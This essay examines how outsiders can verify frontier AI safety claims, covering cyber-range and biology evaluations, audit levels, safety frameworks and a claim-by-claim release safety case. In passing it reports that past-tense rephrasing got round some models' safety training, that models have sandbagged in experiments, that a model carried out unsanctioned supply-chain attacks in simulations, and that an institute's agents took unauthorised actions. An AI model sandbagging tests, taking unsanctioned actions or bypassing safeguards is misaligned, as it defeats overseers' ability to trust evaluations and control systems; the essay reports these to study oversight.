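Benchmark scores on open-weight models can be trusted, whoever runs the tests, only if the benchmark is public too. Outsiders could not repeat CAISI's private PortBench test on DeepSeek V4 Pro, although they had the model. Cost is a smaller obstacle. The Decoder, citing the British institute's figures, reports that one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institute had not tuned the open models for its tests, so their scores may be slightly too low, and an outsider who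 copied the set-up would get the same low scores.

### Closed models and private test ranges

OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of the model with different safeguards. The variants with full production safeguards always refused to help evade biological screening, but one early variant, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request.

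This is a good example of outside testing leading to a quick correction. It also shows that a closed model's name does not identify it well enough, since "GPT-6.2 Astra" covered systems that behaved in opposite ways on the same test. SecureBio explained which variants it had examined, but readers depend on OpenAI to say which one customers use. Sealed hardware could confirm this if companies used it for that purpose.

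The same model name can also refer to different versions over time. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts at the British AI Security Institute. A newer version later completed it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed.

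Luck is a less plausible explanation for the institute's results on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. A model that succeeded three-quarters of the time would have about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12. The result still depends on how the range was set up, which outsiders cannot inspect, and a setup error had given the models extra access.

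Another tester's work makes the overall conclusion more credible. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on different private tests. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, though neither model solved any in the top category. Both testers therefore found a large increase in hacking ability using separate tests, which is stronger evidence that the ability rose than that any particular score is accurate.

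### A biology trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 153 participants to two groups and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. In one group, 76 people could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters.

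Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent, compared with 55 per cent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

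The method was unusually open. The researchers registered their main measure of success before participants started, and they published their code. An independent statistician assigned the groups using NIST's public source of random numbers, at times the researchers had named in advance, much as election auditors roll dice in public. Staff judged the samples without knowing who had used AI.

They did change two rules before learning which participants were in which group, so they could hardly have chosen the changes to favour one side. They cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth, because participants had received too little material to produce the original amount. They also replaced the planned statistical test, which was unsuitable for so few successes. The paper reports both changes.

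Even so, few rivals could repeat the trial. Participants attended an average of about 37 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, for a total of roughly 22,600 hours. A useful repeat would also need more people. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, raising that chance to 90 per cent would take roughly 870 participants.

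The trial also used models that were soon superseded. It ended in August 2025, and Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6 when the paper appeared in February 2026. Repeating the trial with current models would answer a different question, and repeating it with the old ones may become impossible once the companies withdraw them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst case.

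The trial therefore belongs in the conditional group as a method, but the conclusion that AI does not help beginners make viruses would be a weak absence finding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the work and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. However, funders had no authority over the design.

### Training compute and the security of weights

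Checks on the amount of computing used in training and the security of a model's files do not deserve a conditional placing, even though the amount of computing is an exact number and file security sounds like an engineering question. The evidence for both is inside the company, and the kinds of audit that could check it properly do not yet exist.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit. Some of the people who wrote it work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in the subject, but the paper is frank about what each level would miss.

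| Level | Access | Rough cost | Can detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months with the model and some documents | $300,000–600,000 | Dangers that standard tests bring out | Undeclared training; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Undeclared training; sophisticated fraud |
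| 3 | Years of full access and monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Large undeclared training runs; most concealment | Tampered monitoring equipment |
| 4 | Continuous checks, including of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways of cheating |

In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable, but thought the third might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. Until then, anyone relying on a company's declared figure for training compute has to trust the company.

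Security is even harder to check, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. OpenAI said in August that it had strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A second-level auditor could look for basic mistakes in such measures. But the claim that nobody can steal the weights is an absence finding, and it has to cover spies whose methods the auditor may not know.

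### Dangers nobody found, and what a model wants

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or that its safeguards hold, depends on how hard the tester looked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that simply putting a harmful request into the past tense has got round some models' safety training, so a tester who tried only the present tense could honestly have reported that the safeguards held. A model can also make such findings less reliable by doing worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging and which the report says has appeared in experiments.

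A pass-or-fail score can hide how close a model came to passing. When Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the British institute's 32-step attack, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 16 steps on average. Reporting only that Opus 4.6 never finished would have been accurate but a poor guide to what its successors would do within months.

Companies can reduce the harm from weak evidence that a danger is absent by taking precautions while they are unsure. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it tightened security before it had an answer. By September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

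Another problem with tests of honesty and motives is that testers must interpret what a model did. In OpenAI's broader evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The British AI Security Institute found that in simulations the same model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, because the testers put the model in different situations. Outsiders have no agreed way to decide which situations matter more, and a tester who wants a particular result has many situations to choose from.

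OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning, and said that auditors need methods that do not depend on that reasoning alone.

### Incidents, frameworks and acceptable risk

An organisation that admits to an embarrassing incident is usually believable, as the British institute was when it reported its own agents' unauthorised actions. In October it followed up by describing the security changes it had made and the work that remained. But a lack of reports may mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that somebody kept quiet. Outsiders can report an incident themselves only when it reaches them, as one reached Hugging Face in July.

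They also cannot check a company's claims about preventing a repeat. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its safeguards for released products would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI based this claim on its own tests after the event.

Safety frameworks are documents in which companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Phrases such as "may consider" often made it impossible to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is legally unclear what counts as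 a violation.

Some compliance with safety frameworks is publicly visible. In August, OpenAI slowed the development of Astra because its framework required better safeguards first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Outsiders could see the announcement but could not measure how much development had slowed. If frameworks set precise conditions, a second-level auditor could confirm that a company had met them, and this check would move up to the conditional group.

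More precise rules would not make it safe to trust just anyone to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The EU's code of practice asks companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what that is. Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, people would still have to decide how much risk the benefits justify. They can reasonably disagree about that, so a technical tester is a poor choice to make the decision.

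### One release decision, claim by claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a risk is acceptable, with evidence for each step. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how to build one for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and list the easiest ways it could help an attacker, such as turning a person with no technical skill into a competent beginner. For each, they choose test tasks, decide what score would be worrying, and argue that the testers tried hard enough. They also list ways the argument could fail, for example if commercial pressure leads testers to choose tasks the model does badly.

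Their template is for models too weak to add much danger, and GPT-6 Astra is not one of them. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards instead, and "this model is safe to release as regards cyberattack" then breaks down into claims like these:

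| Claim | Can an outsider confirm it? | Can an outsider refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can attack well-defended systems, so it needs strong safeguards | Yes, by running its exploits | Hardly |
| The testers considered every serious kind of attack | No | Yes, by naming one they missed |
| Customers get the version that the testers examined | Not at present | Rarely |
| The safeguards stop attackers from using the model's abilities | No | Yes, with a jailbreak |
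| Only approved users get the most powerful cyber tools | No | If misuse comes to light |
| The model will not start an attack on its own | No | Partly, with a simulation |
| Nobody will steal the weights | No | If a theft comes to light |
| The company will notice misuse and stop it in time | No | Yes, if a victim speaks up |
| The benefits justify the remaining risk | It is a value judgement | Anyone can disagree |

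An outsider can confirm only the first claim, which is the alarming one. The case for release also depends on the next seven, and modest doubts about each add up quickly. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be about 48 per cent. A single false claim need not lead to a disaster.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) addresses only the first claim, because the testers had switched off the safeguards. After a release, thousands of people can try to break the safeguards, and months without a serious jailbreak would be some evidence that they work, but that evidence would come too late for the release decision.

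OpenAI has acknowledged a trade-off in the final claim. Limiting Astra's cyber abilities makes attacks harder but also stops some agencies and businesses from using the model to find and fix their own security weaknesses.

### Partial safeguards for the weak checks

A tester who registers a test in advance publishes the plan, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it, before seeing any results. This makes it harder to drop a test with unwelcome results or move a threshold. It could also help with judgements about how serious a risk is. If an institute had registered which score it would call a "substantial" risk, a director could not quietly change the word to "limited" afterwards.

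Registration does not improve a weak test. It can also discourage effort, because testers find a model's hidden abilities partly by improvising. An institute should therefore register its tasks and a minimum level of effort, but remain free to exceed that minimum. The register must also be public and complete. AsPredicted, the service that Hong and colleagues used, keeps a plan private until the researchers release it, so a researcher could register several studies and reveal only one.

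Rival testers help most in checking findings that a danger is absent, because one counterexample is enough to disprove them. The best rival is someone who gains by finding the danger, such as a competitor, a foreign government or a researcher after a reward. With closed models, though, the company decides which rivals can test the model before release. Rivals may also share blind spots, and in tests of motives they can keep disagreeing with neither side able to prove the other wrong.

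When reports have a fixed publication date, people can tell if one is missing. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect prices in October 2025, users noticed the missing figure because they had been expecting it. AI testers have no such schedule. OpenAI received SecureBio's final report on 13 November and released GPT-6.2 Astra four days later, but SecureBio did not publish its summary until 2 December. A rule that every tester's report must appear by launch day would have given the public that evidence in time for the release. A tester could still meet the deadline with a thin or heavily censored report, and a company could limit what the tester finds by granting access late. A minister could also abolish the schedule, though people would notice.

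These safeguards do little about stolen weights or undeclared training, which leave no public trace. For those, Brundage and colleagues propose unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Inspectors would need the company's consent or the legal power to enter its buildings.
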